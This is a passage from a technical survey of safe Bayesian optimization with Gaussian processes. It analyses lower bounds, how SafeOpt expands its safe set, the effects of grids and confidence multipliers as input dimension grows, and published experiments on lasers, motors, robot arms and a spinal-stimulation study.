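‖s‖² − 4v·s(x) + 4v² = ‖s‖².

The norm has not changed. Any bound B that allows the safe function also allows the unsafe one, for every kernel with k(x,x) = 1 and in every dimension. Only data can rule out the dip. At a measured input x_i the two functions differ by 2v k(x_i,x), so Cai and Scarlett's condition requires, on average,

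Σ k(x_i,x)² ≥ (σ²/2v²) · log(1/(2.4δ)).

For σ = v = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.9. A measurement at x itself counts as 1, and one at an input whose correlation with x is 0.5 counts as 0.25.

Dimension affects the number of measurements through the correlations between points. The earlier example with twenty coordinates had 1,024 corners of the unit cube whose pairwise correlations were all below 0.001, for ν = 5/2 and lengthscale 0.5. Measuring each of the other 1,023 corners once contributes less than 0.002 towards the 1.9 needed at a given corner, so each corner needs measurements at or near it.

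A safe method needs more measurements, because it is not allowed to measure where the dip would be until it has ruled the dip out. If s is level around x, the dipped function is negative wherever the correlation with x exceeds 0.5. Measurements outside that zone count for at most 0.25 each, so the method needs at least 7.5 of them on average before it can certify any point inside the zone.

These are worst cases, because the guarantee has to hold for every function that the norm bound allows. The bound alone does not rule out isolated dips, though a real robot's crash margin may have none.

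### A lower bound for every kernel

The bump argument has to be redone for each kernel, because the cost of a narrow bump depends on the kernel. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, found a version that works for every continuous, non-constant kernel on a closed and bounded region. For the hardest function within the norm bound, the expected regret of any algorithm over T rounds is at least of order

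√(Tγ_T/log T).

Ma and Scarlett use directions in function space instead of separate locations where a peak could be hidden. They start with the best possible allocation of T measurements, allowing fractional measurements. Let D be the effective dimension of this design. Each of the D directions gets about T/D measurements, so a function of height about σ√(D/T) is hard to tell from zero. They construct a family of such functions, each with its peak at a different input, and draw one at random. Whatever inputs the algorithm chooses, the expected log-likelihood ratio between this function and zero is at most 1/32 after T measurements, so the algorithm behaves almost as if the function were zero and misses the peak in most rounds.

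On a finite set of inputs, if two inputs x and x′ satisfy k(x,x) + k(x′,x′) − 2k(x,x′) ≥ 1, the regret is at least (σ/16)√(TD). This holds for any T, and ε/B need not be small. Replacing D by γ_T introduces a factor of log T. This factor is necessary for some kernels, because with only a few possible inputs, γ_T grows like log T while the best achievable regret grows like √T.

For the Matérn kernel, the logarithm drops out and the bound agrees with that of Scarlett and colleagues. For the squared exponential kernel, the new bound is √(T(log T/log log T)^d), with an exponent of d instead of d/2 on log T inside the root. The best known algorithms have regret of order √(Tγ_T) up to logarithmic factors, so γ_T is a nearly accurate measure of difficulty for every kernel of this type. No algorithm can do much better without a stronger assumption about the function. However, the bound applies to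 regret summed over all rounds and does not by itself limit the accuracy of a final estimate.

### Learning dynamics safely

Prajapat and colleagues carry the 2017 lower bound over to a robot that learns its own dynamics. They construct a special case in which the next state is f(u) plus noise, where u is the action and f is unknown, and the reward is the next state itself. Choosing the best action is then the same as finding the maximum of f from noisy readings. Any algorithm that learns to control such a system to within ε needs at least of order

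(σ²/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(n/2) measurements for the squared exponential kernel, and

(σ²/ε²)(B/ε)^(n/ν) for the Matérn kernel.

The theorem takes n to be the number of state variables. In the construction, the action is the only input of f, so n should be the number of coordinates of the action. The special case also has state constraints so wide that they never matter. The lower bound therefore reflects only what learning requires, and safety could make the true requirement higher.

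For the squared exponential kernel, Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm SageDynX needs at most on the order of (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(2n) measurements, up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on n. They describe this as matching the lower bound up to the constant in the exponent, which is 2 instead of ½. The two bounds are close as ε goes to zero, since both are 1/ε² times a power of a logarithm, but they are far apart at a practical accuracy. With n = 6, as for the six state variables of their simulated drone, and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 9 × 10^7 in the upper bound and 98 in the lower bound.

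For the Matérn kernel, the upper and lower bounds differ in the power of 1/ε. With the exact rate of γ_T, the counting argument gives an upper bound of (1/ε)^(2(2ν+d)/(2ν−d)) if d < 2ν and no bound otherwise, while the lower bound is (1/ε)^(2+d/ν). With ν = 5/2 and d = 4, the exponents are 18 and 3.6. The drone's dynamics depend on six state variables and two actions, so d = 8, and for this kernel the proof guarantees that exploration finishes only if ν > 4.

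## Why the safe set expands slowly or stops

A safe explorer may measure only inside the safe set, and it must use those measurements to determine whether other inputs are safe. Its progress depends on the safety margin s(x) near the edge of the set, the confidence width there, and the distance to the next candidate input.

### SafeOpt step by step

Sui and colleagues' algorithm SafeOpt searches a finite list of inputs, usually a grid. It assumes that the constraint function s has a Lipschitz constant L, so s(x) and s(x′) differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

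At the start of each round, SafeOpt computes the confidence interval at every grid point and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that point. The lower bound low_t(x) can therefore only rise, and the upper bound high_t(x) can only fall. An input x′ joins the safe set if some input x already in the set satisfies

low_t(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0.

The Gaussian process supplies the bound at x, and the slope limit carries it over to x′.

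SafeOpt then lists the expanders, which are the safe inputs where a high enough measurement could enlarge the safe set. A safe input x is an expander if high_t(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0 for at least one x′ outside the set. SafeOpt also lists the potential maximizers, which are the safe inputs whose upper bound on the objective f is at least as high as the highest lower bound. It measures only inputs on these two lists, choosing the one with the widest confidence interval.

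The norm bound B gives a valid Lipschitz constant L. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* restates the result that a function with norm at most B changes by at most B√(2 − 2k(x,x′)) between x and x′. For the squared exponential kernel, this is at most B|x − x′|/l, so L = B/l works. For the Matérn kernel, the constant is 1.29B/l when ν = 5/2 and 1.73B/l when ν = 3/2. When ν = 1/2, the kernel has a kink at distance zero, so no finite L works for every function with norm at most B.

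In practice, engineers often drop the Lipschitz rule. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a wrong Lipschitz constant L makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe, and in their robot experiments they certify an input whenever its own lower confidence bound is above zero. The safety proof still holds with this change, but they do not prove that this version explores everything it could.

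### The reachable safe set

No safe algorithm is guaranteed to find every safe input, so SafeOpt's guarantee refers to a smaller set. Suppose the engineer knew s to within ε everywhere in a set S. The Lipschitz rule would then add every x′ for which some x in S satisfies s(x) − ε − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0. Repeating this from S_0 until no more inputs can be added gives the reachable safe set at accuracy ε, written R_ε.

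For example, let s(x) = 1 − x, with S_0 containing only x = 0 and ε = 0.1. With L = 1, the first application certifies everything up to 0.9. At 0.9 the margin equals ε, so expansion ends there, although inputs up to 1 are safe. With L = 2, the first application reaches 0.45, the second 0.675 and the third about 0.79. Each application halves the remaining distance to 0.9.

A grid also changes the target. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and points 0.25 apart, expansion ends at 0.75, because the margin there is 0.25 and subtracting ε leaves 0.15, less than the 0.25 needed to certify the next point as safe.

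### The theorem and the size of the set

SafeOpt is certain to have finished, with probability at least 1 − δ, by the first round t that satisfies

t/(β_t²γ_t) ≥ C(|R_0| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²).

Here |R_0| is the number of grid points in the reachable safe set for ε = 0. From then on, the value of the input SafeOpt recommends is within ε of the best value in R_ε, and no measurement has been unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues add separate constraints, so each round yields several readings and γ_t becomes the information gain for that larger number of readings.

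The product β_t²γ_t, the constant C and the factor 1/ε² come from applying the previous section's sum of posterior variances to confidence widths of 2β_tσ_t(x).

The bound depends on the size of the set because the proof assumes the worst case, in which the safe set grows by only one point at a time. While the safe set stays the same, the two lists can only get shorter. After N rounds without expansion, the widest interval on them is at most √(Cβ_t²γ_t/N), so once N reaches Cβ_t²γ_t/ε², no interval on them is wider than ε. The Lipschitz rule must then add a point, unless exploration is complete. There can therefore be as many blocks of N rounds as there are points to add.

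On a grid with m settings per coordinate, |R_0| can be as large as m^d. This exponential factor multiplies any growth with d already in β_t²γ_t. With ε = 0.5 and the squared exponential bounds from the earlier tables, one coordinate with 100 settings requires about 1.3 million measurements, while four coordinates with ten settings each require 29 billion. Both figures hold β_t²γ_t at its value for 1,000 measurements, although it keeps growing.

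A better count removes most of this. In the proof, the information count restarts after every expansion, but the engineer's data accumulate over the whole run. If the widest interval on the lists is narrower than ε, the next update adds at least one grid point or exploration is complete, so there are at most |R_0| such rounds. In every other round the width is at least ε, which can happen at most Cβ_t²γ_t/ε² times in the entire run. The bound therefore adds the set size instead of multiplying by it. The set size drops out if the algorithm applies the Lipschitz rule repeatedly before each measurement, until it adds no more points. The figures fall to about 13,000 and 2.9 million.

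The set-size factor is therefore a weakness of the proof and not a cost of safety. The growth of β_t²γ_t remains.

### Later guarantees

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to a rover that has to drive to each place it measures. An input counts as reachable only if the rover can get there from the current set and can return through places it has already certified. The bound keeps the factor |R_0| and uses the first multiplier for a fixed function, which was 4,784 in the earlier comparison.

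*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, a recent paper, still has a factor that depends on the set size, |R_0| + 1. Its multiplier β_t is based on the square root of the sum of its squared noise bounds, so it grows like √t if those bounds do not shrink. In the paper, finishing in finite time requires β_t to grow no faster than √t, and when this holds is left open. Growth at exactly that rate would not be enough, because β_t²γ_t would still outgrow t.

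Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, avoid both the grid and the constant L. For each safe input x and any other input z, their rule computes how much a reading at x would on average reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It then measures at the x with the largest reduction. Their theorem has no set-size factor, but it applies only once the safe set has stopped growing. If |μ_t(x)| stays below some M in that set, the posterior variance there falls below ε after N further rounds, where N is the smallest number with

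C′γ_N/N ≤ b(ε), C′ = log 2/(σ² log(1 + 1/σ²)),

b(ε) = log 2 · exp(−0.459M²/ε) · [1 − √(σ²/(0.918ε + σ²))].

The exponential makes b(ε) tiny for small ε. With M = 1 and σ² = 0.01, N must be about 3,100 times γ_N to guarantee a variance of 0.1, and 7 × 10^21 times γ_N to guarantee 0.01. The greedy rule's bound guarantees 0.01 when N is only 43 times γ_N. The guaranteed variance falls like 0.459M²/log(N/γ_N), so halving it requires roughly squaring N/γ_N.

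This slowness affects expansion less than it seems to. An input whose mean lies ten standard deviations above the threshold is almost certainly safe, so another reading there adds almost no information about safety, and the rule measures elsewhere. Where the mean is close to zero, the exponential is close to 1, and reaching a variance of 0.01 takes only about 78γ_N readings. The theorem's guarantee is slow because it also requires accuracy in the interior of the safe set.

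The theorem's justification for M also has a gap. Bottero and colleagues note that |μ_t(x)| is at most 2β_t with high probability. But the proven β_t grows with the information gain, so 2β_t is not a constant bound, and it is least useful in high dimension.

In later work, Bottero and colleagues define which inputs their rule can reach, without using a slope limit in the definition. They consider every data set whose intervals contain the true s everywhere and have βσ of at most ε on the current set. An input is reachable in one step if the models from all these data sets certify it. In the version published in 2026, they show that the method learns the best value in this reachable set to any precision.

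Prajapat and colleagues use a single count over the whole run, which is why their bound on the number of planning rounds, told in the previous section, contains no set size. They pay elsewhere. Their robot has to steer towards informative states using dynamics that it does not know yet, so the actual path drifts away from the planned one. To be sure of meeting a width of ε_c on the actual path, the plan has to contain a width of at least

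ε_d = ε_c + L_w(ε_c + η) · Σ_(k<H) (L + L_w)^k.

L and L_w limit the slopes of the controlled dynamics and of the width, η bounds the noise, and H is the number of steps in a plan. With L = 1, L_w = 0.5, H = 10 and no noise, ε_d is 58 times ε_c. Because the measurement bound contains 1/ε_c², the bound for a given ε_d is over 3,000 times as large as it would be without drift. The ratio of ε_d to ε_c grows exponentially with H, in addition to the effect of dimension.

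### Testing the growth assumption

Prajapat and colleagues assume that β_n²γ_n grows more slowly than n. They call this assumption "not restrictive" and name the Matérn kernel among those that satisfy it. With their multiplier β_n, the known growth rates guarantee this for the Matérn kernel only when d < 2ν. Their simulated car has four state variables and two controls, so d = 6 and a Matérn model of it would need ν > 3 for the guarantee to hold.

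SafeOpt's theorem has the same requirement, since t/(β_t²γ_t) must grow without bound to be guaranteed to pass the theorem's threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues tune two controller parameters with a Matérn kernel of ν = 3/2, which meets the requirement, but the same kernel would not meet it with a third parameter. The squared exponential kernel meets it for every d, though the number of evaluations needed before t exceeds β_t²γ_t may be enormous.

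### How far one measurement reaches

These theorems bound a whole run. A single step is easier to work out exactly. Suppose the engineer knows, without noise, that s equals y > 0 at some input, and has no other data. At an input with correlation k to that one, the posterior mean is ky and the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − k²). The lower bound is at least zero if

ky ≥ β√(1 − k²), or k² ≥ 1/(1 + y²/β²).

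For the squared exponential kernel k² = exp(−r²/l²), so the measurement certifies every input within

r = l√(log(1 + y²/β²)).

For y = 1, this step is 0.47l at β = 2 and 0.10l at β = 10. Once β is well above y, the step is close to ly/β, so doubling β roughly halves it. The Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 behaves similarly, with steps about 23% shorter. With ν = 1/2, the formula becomes r = (l/2)log(1 + y²/β²), so the step shrinks roughly as 1/β², from 0.11l at β = 2 to 0.005l at β = 10.

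The number of coordinates affects the step through β, although it does not appear in the formula itself. It also affects the fraction of the domain that a step covers. A ball of radius 0.25 fills 20% of the unit square but about two millionths of the ten-dimensional unit cube. The largest ball that fits inside either domain, with radius 0.5, fills 79% of the square and 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube.

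The table combines these effects for y = 1 and l = 1, using the multipliers derived earlier for 1,000 measurements with the squared exponential kernel. The last column gives the distance between neighbouring points when a million points are spread evenly over the cube, each at the centre of its own cell.

| Coordinates d | β | Certified radius | Share of the cube | Spacing of a million grid points |
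|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 0.115 | 23% | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 0.073 | 1.7% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 0.048 | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 30.7 | 0.033 | 6 millionths | 0.032 |
| 5 | 42.2 | 0.024 | 4 hundred-millionths | 0.063 |
| 6 | 55.2 | 0.018 | 2 ten-billionths | 0.1 |

With four coordinates, the certified radius is just longer than the grid spacing. With five, it is less than half as long, so the measurement certifies no other grid point.

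The table describes a single exact measurement. In a real run, noise shortens the step, while several measurements near the edge lengthen it because they give the model information about the slope of s as well as its value. Early in a run, β is also smaller than the values shown.

### The grid

The spacing of a million points is 10^(−6/d), which is 0.001 for two coordinates, 0.1 for six and 0.5 for twenty. The Lipschitz rule certifies an input's nearest neighbour only if the input's lower bound is at least L times the spacing. If B = 2 and l = 1, then L = 2 and the lower bound must be at least 0.002 for two coordinates, 0.2 for six and 1 for twenty. Since |s(x)| cannot exceed B = 2, an explorer working in twenty coordinates can move only from inputs whose value is at least half the maximum possible.

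The engineer could use a finer grid. A margin of 0.1 with L = 2 requires a spacing of 0.05, or 20 settings per coordinate. The grid then has 400 points for two coordinates, 64 million for six and about 10^26 for twenty. SafeOpt has to compute an interval at every point in every round, and in the original theorem the number of points also multiplies the measurement bound. For this reason, Bottero and colleagues consider methods of this type hard to apply above three coordinates.

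Turchetta and colleagues had this problem with only two coordinates. Their map of Mars has a resolution of one metre, and they had to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and useful exploration. They write that with a finer grid, the model could still have generalized to neighbouring places under more cautious parameters. A coarse grid therefore gives the engineer an incentive to assume a smoother function than the evidence supports.

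Using a single L for the whole domain restricts expansion further, because L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere. Bottero and colleagues use the function s(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05, which is safe everywhere and becomes almost flat as x increases. For x ≥ 0 its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so L = 1 is valid. If inputs are spaced 0.1 apart, s must be at least 0.1 at one input to certify the next as safe, and it falls below that at x = 3. SafeOpt stops there however much data it has, although the slope at that point has a magnitude of only 0.05.

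SafeOpt's theorem still holds in all these cases, but its target R_ε shrinks with the grid. If no input in S_0 has enough margin to certify a neighbour as safe, R_ε equals S_0, and the algorithm meets its guarantee without expanding the safe set.

### Slow, blocked or unproved

A safe set may hardly grow in a hundred rounds for any of four reasons, which call for different responses.

Expansion may just be slow. Near the true safety boundary, the margin y shrinks, and so does the step of about ly/β. If s declines with slope 1/l, each step reduces the remaining margin by a fraction of about 1/β. Reaching a tenth of the initial margin takes about 22 steps at β = 10 and 126 at β = 55. The safe set is still growing in this case, so more measurements are the right response.

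Under the Lipschitz rule, extra measurements do not help when the grid is too coarse, because even exact knowledge of s cannot certify a neighbour farther than s(x)/L from x. An engineer can test for this by adding a few grid points just beyond the edge of the safe set. If the rule certifies them immediately, the original grid was too coarse. In a version that uses only the Gaussian process's lower bounds, more data near the edge can still certify the next grid point.

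A third possibility is that the confidence width is too large for the margin. After n readings at one input, the standard deviation there is about σ/√n, and the lower bound is positive only if

n > β²σ²/y².

Until then the measured input cannot certify any neighbour. With σ = 0.1 and y = 0.1, the five-coordinate multiplier of 42.2 would require about 1,800 readings at one input, and the multiplier would have risen further by then. If the engineer computes β from the realized information gain, repeated readings at a single input barely raise β, and 27 readings are enough (for B = 1 and δ = 0.01). A smaller valid multiplier can therefore allow the safe set to expand in a run that looks stuck. SafeOpt may also stop refining an interval once its width reaches the accuracy target ε, so a region whose margins are all below ε can stay closed.

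In the fourth situation, the algorithm makes progress, but the proof that exploration will finish no longer applies. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and six coordinates, β_t²γ_t may grow faster than t, and then no round satisfies the theorem's inequality. The algorithm uses the actual posterior at each input rather than that inequality, so one precise reading of y = 1 still certifies a ball of radius 0.08l at β = 10. The engineer loses the guarantee that exploration will finish and any bound on how long it will take. The safety guarantee still holds because it requires only that the confidence intervals are valid.

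### Exploring towards a goal

Someone tuning a robot wants a good controller and has little need to identify every safe one. It is therefore fair to object that most of the bounds above include the evaluations needed to identify them all. SafeOpt already avoids some of these evaluations by ignoring safe inputs that can neither expand the safe set nor be the best, but it still explores every expander, including those that don't help find a better controller.

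SageDynX, by Prajapat and colleagues, computes two rewards. The optimistic one is the highest reward that any policy could earn under the most favorable dynamics consistent with the data. The other is the highest reward that the algorithm can guarantee with a policy that is safe under all dynamics consistent with the data. The algorithm stops exploring when the two are close enough, even if some regions remain unexplored. Until then, it looks for informative measurements, preferably near the path that the optimistic policy would take.

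This approach takes far fewer readings than exploring the whole domain. Along a straight line, the squared exponential kernel is the same as in one dimension, so the realized information gain is that of a one-dimensional problem. The diagonal of the ten-dimensional unit cube is 3.16 long. With l = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the method behind the earlier table bounds the gain from 1,000 readings along the diagonal by 53 nats, which gives β = 11.8. For readings spread over the whole cube, β could be as high as 69. If the margin stays at 1, ten readings at one point on the diagonal certify the next 0.079 of it, so crossing the diagonal takes about 40 such steps, or 400 readings. Covering the cube would take more than 40 billion balls of radius 0.079.

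An optimizer that only looks for high values inside the current safe set can get stuck. Bottero and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which the best safe input lies beyond the right-hand edge of the safe set, but the objective is low at that edge. The optimizer concentrates on the left, where the values are higher, and never takes the readings that would expand the safe set to the right. A goal-directed method therefore needs to estimate how valuable inputs outside the safe set might be. SageDynX does this with its optimistic plan.

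Optimistic exploration can need many measurements in high dimension, because at first almost every unexplored region could contain something better, and the algorithm has to rule these regions out before its two reward estimates meet. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case SageDynX has to learn the dynamics everywhere, and they give it the same upper bound as full exploration. Their lower bound also applies to goal-directed methods, because it concerns finding a near-optimal policy rather than mapping the domain. Optimism saves many measurements when a few readings are enough to show that most directions are unpromising, but the saving disappears when the best reward could be anywhere.

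## What experiments show as the number of inputs rises

Published tests of safe exploration range from two inputs to 3,575. A method may slow down or stall as inputs are added because its grid is too coarse, because it fails to find the best point to measure next, or because its confidence intervals are too wide to certify new points as safe. Information gain affects only the width of the intervals, and few experiments separate the effect of that width from the other two causes.

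### Searching along lines

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduces SafeLineBO, one way to avoid SafeOpt's grid problem. SafeLineBO draws a line through the best input found so far, runs SafeOpt along it, then repeats with a new line through the new best input. Each line needs only a one-dimensional grid, however many coordinates the input has.

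The experiments compared the line methods with a baseline on three standard functions: Camelback with two inputs, Hartmann with six, and a Gaussian bump with ten. Each function served as its own safety constraint, and each test was repeated 100 times. The baseline was ordinary SafeOpt for two inputs and, for six and ten, SwarmSafeOpt, which replaces the grid with a moving swarm of candidate points. The line methods clearly beat both.

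A fine grid is practical in two dimensions, so a coarse grid cannot explain why SafeOpt performed worse there. The methods also used the same kernel settings, so the same data would have given them equally wide confidence intervals. The difference in performance probably came from where each method chose to measure. We cannot tell from this comparison how much statistical uncertainty slowed all of them.

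Kirschner and colleagues then tuned SwissFEL, an X-ray laser in Switzerland, using 5 to 40 parameters chosen by its operators. Each reading takes less than a second, so an optimizer that takes longer than that to choose the next input slows the tuning. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than at the experts' previous setting, and SafeLineBO, the version with the safety rule, had kept it above the required minimum. Monitors for electron loss, the other safety constraint, were unavailable at the time. The only run with 40 parameters is labeled in its caption as LineBO, the version without the safety rule, although Kirschner and colleagues write in their conclusion that they used SafeLineBO with up to 40 parameters.

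SafeLineBO searches along lines, so it can get stuck if the safe set is U-shaped. The straight path from one arm to the other crosses unsafe inputs, whereas SafeOpt can reach the other arm by exploring around the bend.

In a test without safety constraints, Kirschner and colleagues changed almost nothing but the input dimension d, adding 10 irrelevant coordinates to the Camelback function and 14 to Hartmann. GP-UCB searched all 12 coordinates of the enlarged Camelback and still did very well. The number of coordinates is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when most of them have no effect.

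### The same functions with fewer evaluations

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* tests the same three functions with 150 evaluations for Camelback and 200 for each of the other two. Studies of line search often use 400 to 1,000. Its method, SafeCtrlBO, first measures along the edge of the safe set and then optimizes inside it. It uses an additive kernel, which models the function as a sum of terms that each depend on a few coordinates. With the smaller budget, the line methods improved slowly, while SafeCtrlBO did well at six and ten coordinates. Both teams set kernel parameters by hand, and each found that its own method performed better, so the ranking may depend on budget and tuning as much as on dimension.

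None of the safe methods violated a safety threshold in these tests. An optimizer that ignored safety violated one in 7% of its evaluations with two coordinates, 19% with six and 63% with ten. The safe region therefore changes with d. For the ten-coordinate bump, it is a ball of radius 0.76 around the peak, which fills about 0.016% of the domain if each coordinate runs from −1 to 1.

The study also tested SafeCtrlBO without the additive kernel. This version did no worse than SwarmStageOpt, a swarm method that likewise expands first and optimizes later, so measuring only along the edge seems to do little harm. Only the kernel differs between this version and the full SafeCtrlBO, so comparing the two is the closest these studies come to testing statistical uncertainty. According to the paper, the additive kernel helps at six and ten coordinates.

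The hardware test tuned six gains of an electric motor's controller, with five runs of 100 evaluations per method.

| Method | Best score | Threshold violations in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial controller | 11.7 | – |
| Three line methods | 12.2 to 14.7 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| SwarmSafeOpt | 21.4 | 39 |
| SwarmStageOpt | 23.7 | 61 |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 |

The line methods monitored one threshold and the others monitored three, so violation counts are not comparable between the two groups. The reported scores also differ from those given by applying the paper's formula to the response times, overshoots and errors it lists. Recomputing them gives 26.0 for the initial controller and 42.7 for SafeCtrlBO, which still ranks first.

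Most of the violations were slow or inaccurate responses, which count as breaches of soft limits in the study, and no damage from excessive current was observed. Under the safety theorem, however, the probability that a run contains any violation, soft or not, is at most δ, and SafeCtrlBO averaged about eight per run. Unless noisy readings explain these violations, some of its confidence bounds were wrong.

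The motor test provides little evidence about low-order structure, because its kernel included interactions of every order up to six. To choose the next input, the algorithm worked out which safe inputs could expand the safe set, which took about 48 seconds per iteration. Restricting the choice to the edge of that set reduced this to 28 seconds.

### Counting only the inputs explored

The reported dimension of a test can exceed the number of inputs the algorithm explores. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-dimensional and an eleven-dimensional task for a simulated robot arm. The first has six state variables, such as positions and velocities, and the algorithm explored two controller parameters. The second has seven state variables, and the algorithm explored four controller parameters. In a test on a real arm, it explored three.

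GoSafeOpt records the states that the arm passes through under safe controllers. It later tries controllers outside the safe set, and switches to a known safe one if the arm nears a state where safe recovery is no longer guaranteed. This lets it find safe regions that are separated from the starting set by unsafe ones.

In the two-parameter task, over 20 runs of 200 evaluations, GoSafeOpt found a safe region separate from the one it started in. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller because it cannot cross a gap in the safe set, whatever the number of inputs. About 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's evaluations were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. In the four-parameter task, GoSafeOpt beat SwarmSafeOpt, and neither made an unsafe evaluation. An optimizer that only discourages unsafe choices performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe evaluations. On the real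 arm, GoSafeOpt again beat SwarmSafeOpt, with no violations in three runs of 50 evaluations each.

Grid resolution did limit GoSafe, the method's predecessor. GoSafe needs a grid over the states as well as the parameters, and Sukhija and colleagues could not apply it to any of these tasks. They did not study very high-dimensional parameter spaces.

Bottero and colleagues describe their grid-free method as scalable, but choosing each input requires a search over pairs of inputs, which means 2d numbers at once. In higher dimensions they therefore search along random lines, as Kirschner and colleagues do. The 2024 version of their paper tests this in four and six dimensions, with 30 runs each, and their method found better safe values than SafeOpt-style rules. However, the noise was stronger in one half of the domain and only their rule accounted for this, so the test shows an advantage under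 uneven noise. The use of random lines suggests that, as d grows, the method's first difficulty is finding the next input.

### A thousand inputs and a looser safety rule

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) say in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* that safe methods may struggle to expand the safe set at all when there are more than about ten parameters. They attribute this to the sparse grid. In their test with 1,000 coordinates, of which 40 affected the function, SafeOpt never expanded the safe set beyond its starting points.

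Statistical uncertainty would have limited SafeOpt there even on a much finer grid. The test functions were random draws from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel and a lengthscale of 0.05. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, two random inputs are typically 2.6 apart in the 40 relevant coordinates, or 52 lengthscales, so a measurement at one gives almost no information about the other. With ν = 5/2, a confidence multiplier of 2 and the test's safety threshold of −0.75, a noise-free measurement of 1 lets SafeOpt certify inputs as safe only up to 0.036 away. A million evenly spread grid points would be about 0.7 apart, too far for SafeOpt to move between them. A fine enough grid would have let it move, but only in steps of about 0.036 across a cube whose diagonal is 6.3.

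Wei and colleagues' own method, HDSafeBO, compresses the inputs into fewer coordinates while roughly preserving distances. It searches only a box around the best safe input so far, and shrinks the box after repeated failures. It also relaxes the safety rule. SafeOpt accepts an input only if the lower end of its confidence interval lies above the threshold, but HDSafeBO requires this only of the upper end.

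HDSafeBO judges safety by the upper confidence bound instead of the lower one, so it may try an input unless the data indicate that the input is unsafe. An input that the data provide no information about has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so with a multiplier of 2 its upper bound is 2 and HDSafeBO may try it. Under the paper's guarantee, each accepted input has a minimum probability of being safe, but this is only 2.3% for a multiplier of 2. Wei and colleagues say that the upper bound is permissible only when the required probability is below 50%. For stricter requirements, the method has to use the lower bound.

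In the 1,000-coordinate test, 81% of HDSafeBO's choices were safe, against 77% to 78% for the five other methods. Random choices would be safe 77% of the time, because that is the probability that a function value with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds the threshold of −0.75. The amounts by which 300 random choices fall below the threshold have an expected total of 39.4. Four of the other methods had totals between 38.7 and 39.6, so they had learned practically nothing about safety. The line method's total was 36.6 and HDSafeBO's was 27.4.

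Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on this total that depends on the maximum information gain, γ_T. For 300 evaluations, a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and γ_T at its upper limit, the bound is about 4,600, more than 100 times the total that random choice would produce.

The largest test involved a controller with 3,575 parameters for a simulated hand with 55 muscles, which had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. A controller counted as safe if the bottle landed no faster than the average for random controllers. Grouping muscles that work together reduced the number of parameters to 325. The other methods made no progress with all 3,575, and even with 325 they were less efficient than HDSafeBO and made more unsafe choices. Performance was similar for multipliers from 0 to 16. At 16, the upper-bound rule excludes hardly anything, so much of the safety probably came from searching close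 to controllers that had already worked. Removing the rule led to more unsafe choices early on, so it did help somewhat.

HDSafeBO also chose spinal stimulation settings for a paralysed patient. Three of its 441 recommendations were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury. Therapists had limited the settings to clinically plausible ones and supplied 132 initial trials, and they supervised every trial. Wei and colleagues warn that their method may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

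### The multipliers in use

HDSafeBO used a multiplier of 2, and the robot-arm tests used 3 or 4. The motor study gives the theoretical formula, which contains the information gain, but no numerical value for its experiments. The laser study gives no value either.

The table compares the robot-arm multipliers with the self-normalized bound. The bound uses each test's noise setting for the constraint, with B = 1, R = σ and δ = 0.01. The fourth column covers the case where every evaluation repeated one input, which gives the lowest possible information gain. The last column covers the case where all the inputs were unrelated.

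| Robot-arm test | Parameters explored | Multiplier used | Valid multiplier, one input repeated | Valid multiplier, unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reaching, 200 evaluations | 2 | 4 | 5.4 | 31.5 |
| Simulated path, 200 evaluations | 4 | 3 | 5.4 | 31.5 |
| Real arm, 50 evaluations | 3 | 3 | 4.9 | 12.6 |

All three constants are smaller than the theorem requires. Accepting a higher failure probability δ does not help, because by the end of a run the information gain term alone raises the required multiplier above each constant. A larger B would raise the required multiplier further.

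A valid multiplier would have slowed these experiments considerably. In the four-parameter task, one exact measurement of 1 certifies a region around the measured point as safe. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 5.4 cuts the radius of that region by 43%, which leaves about a tenth of its volume. Raising it to 31.5 leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the volume.

Success with a constant multiplier only weakly supports the guarantees. The algorithm worked on functions milder than the worst case the theorem has to cover, and the safe set might not have grown as far with the theorem's own multiplier.

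A lack of violations is also limited evidence, because the theorem bounds the probability of failure over a whole run, so each run counts as only one trial. After three runs without a violation, that probability could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). The upper limit falls to 14% after 20 such runs and 3% after 100. It would take 299 to show that the probability is below 1%.

### A test that would isolate information gain

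Tang and Paulson found that an unsuitable lengthscale can leave the model too complex or too simple as the input dimension d and the size of the search region change. When they scaled the lengthscale with both, a standard optimizer without safety constraints improved. If an experiment raises d at a fixed lengthscale, changes in the safe set may therefore reflect a badly fitted model as well as a harder problem.

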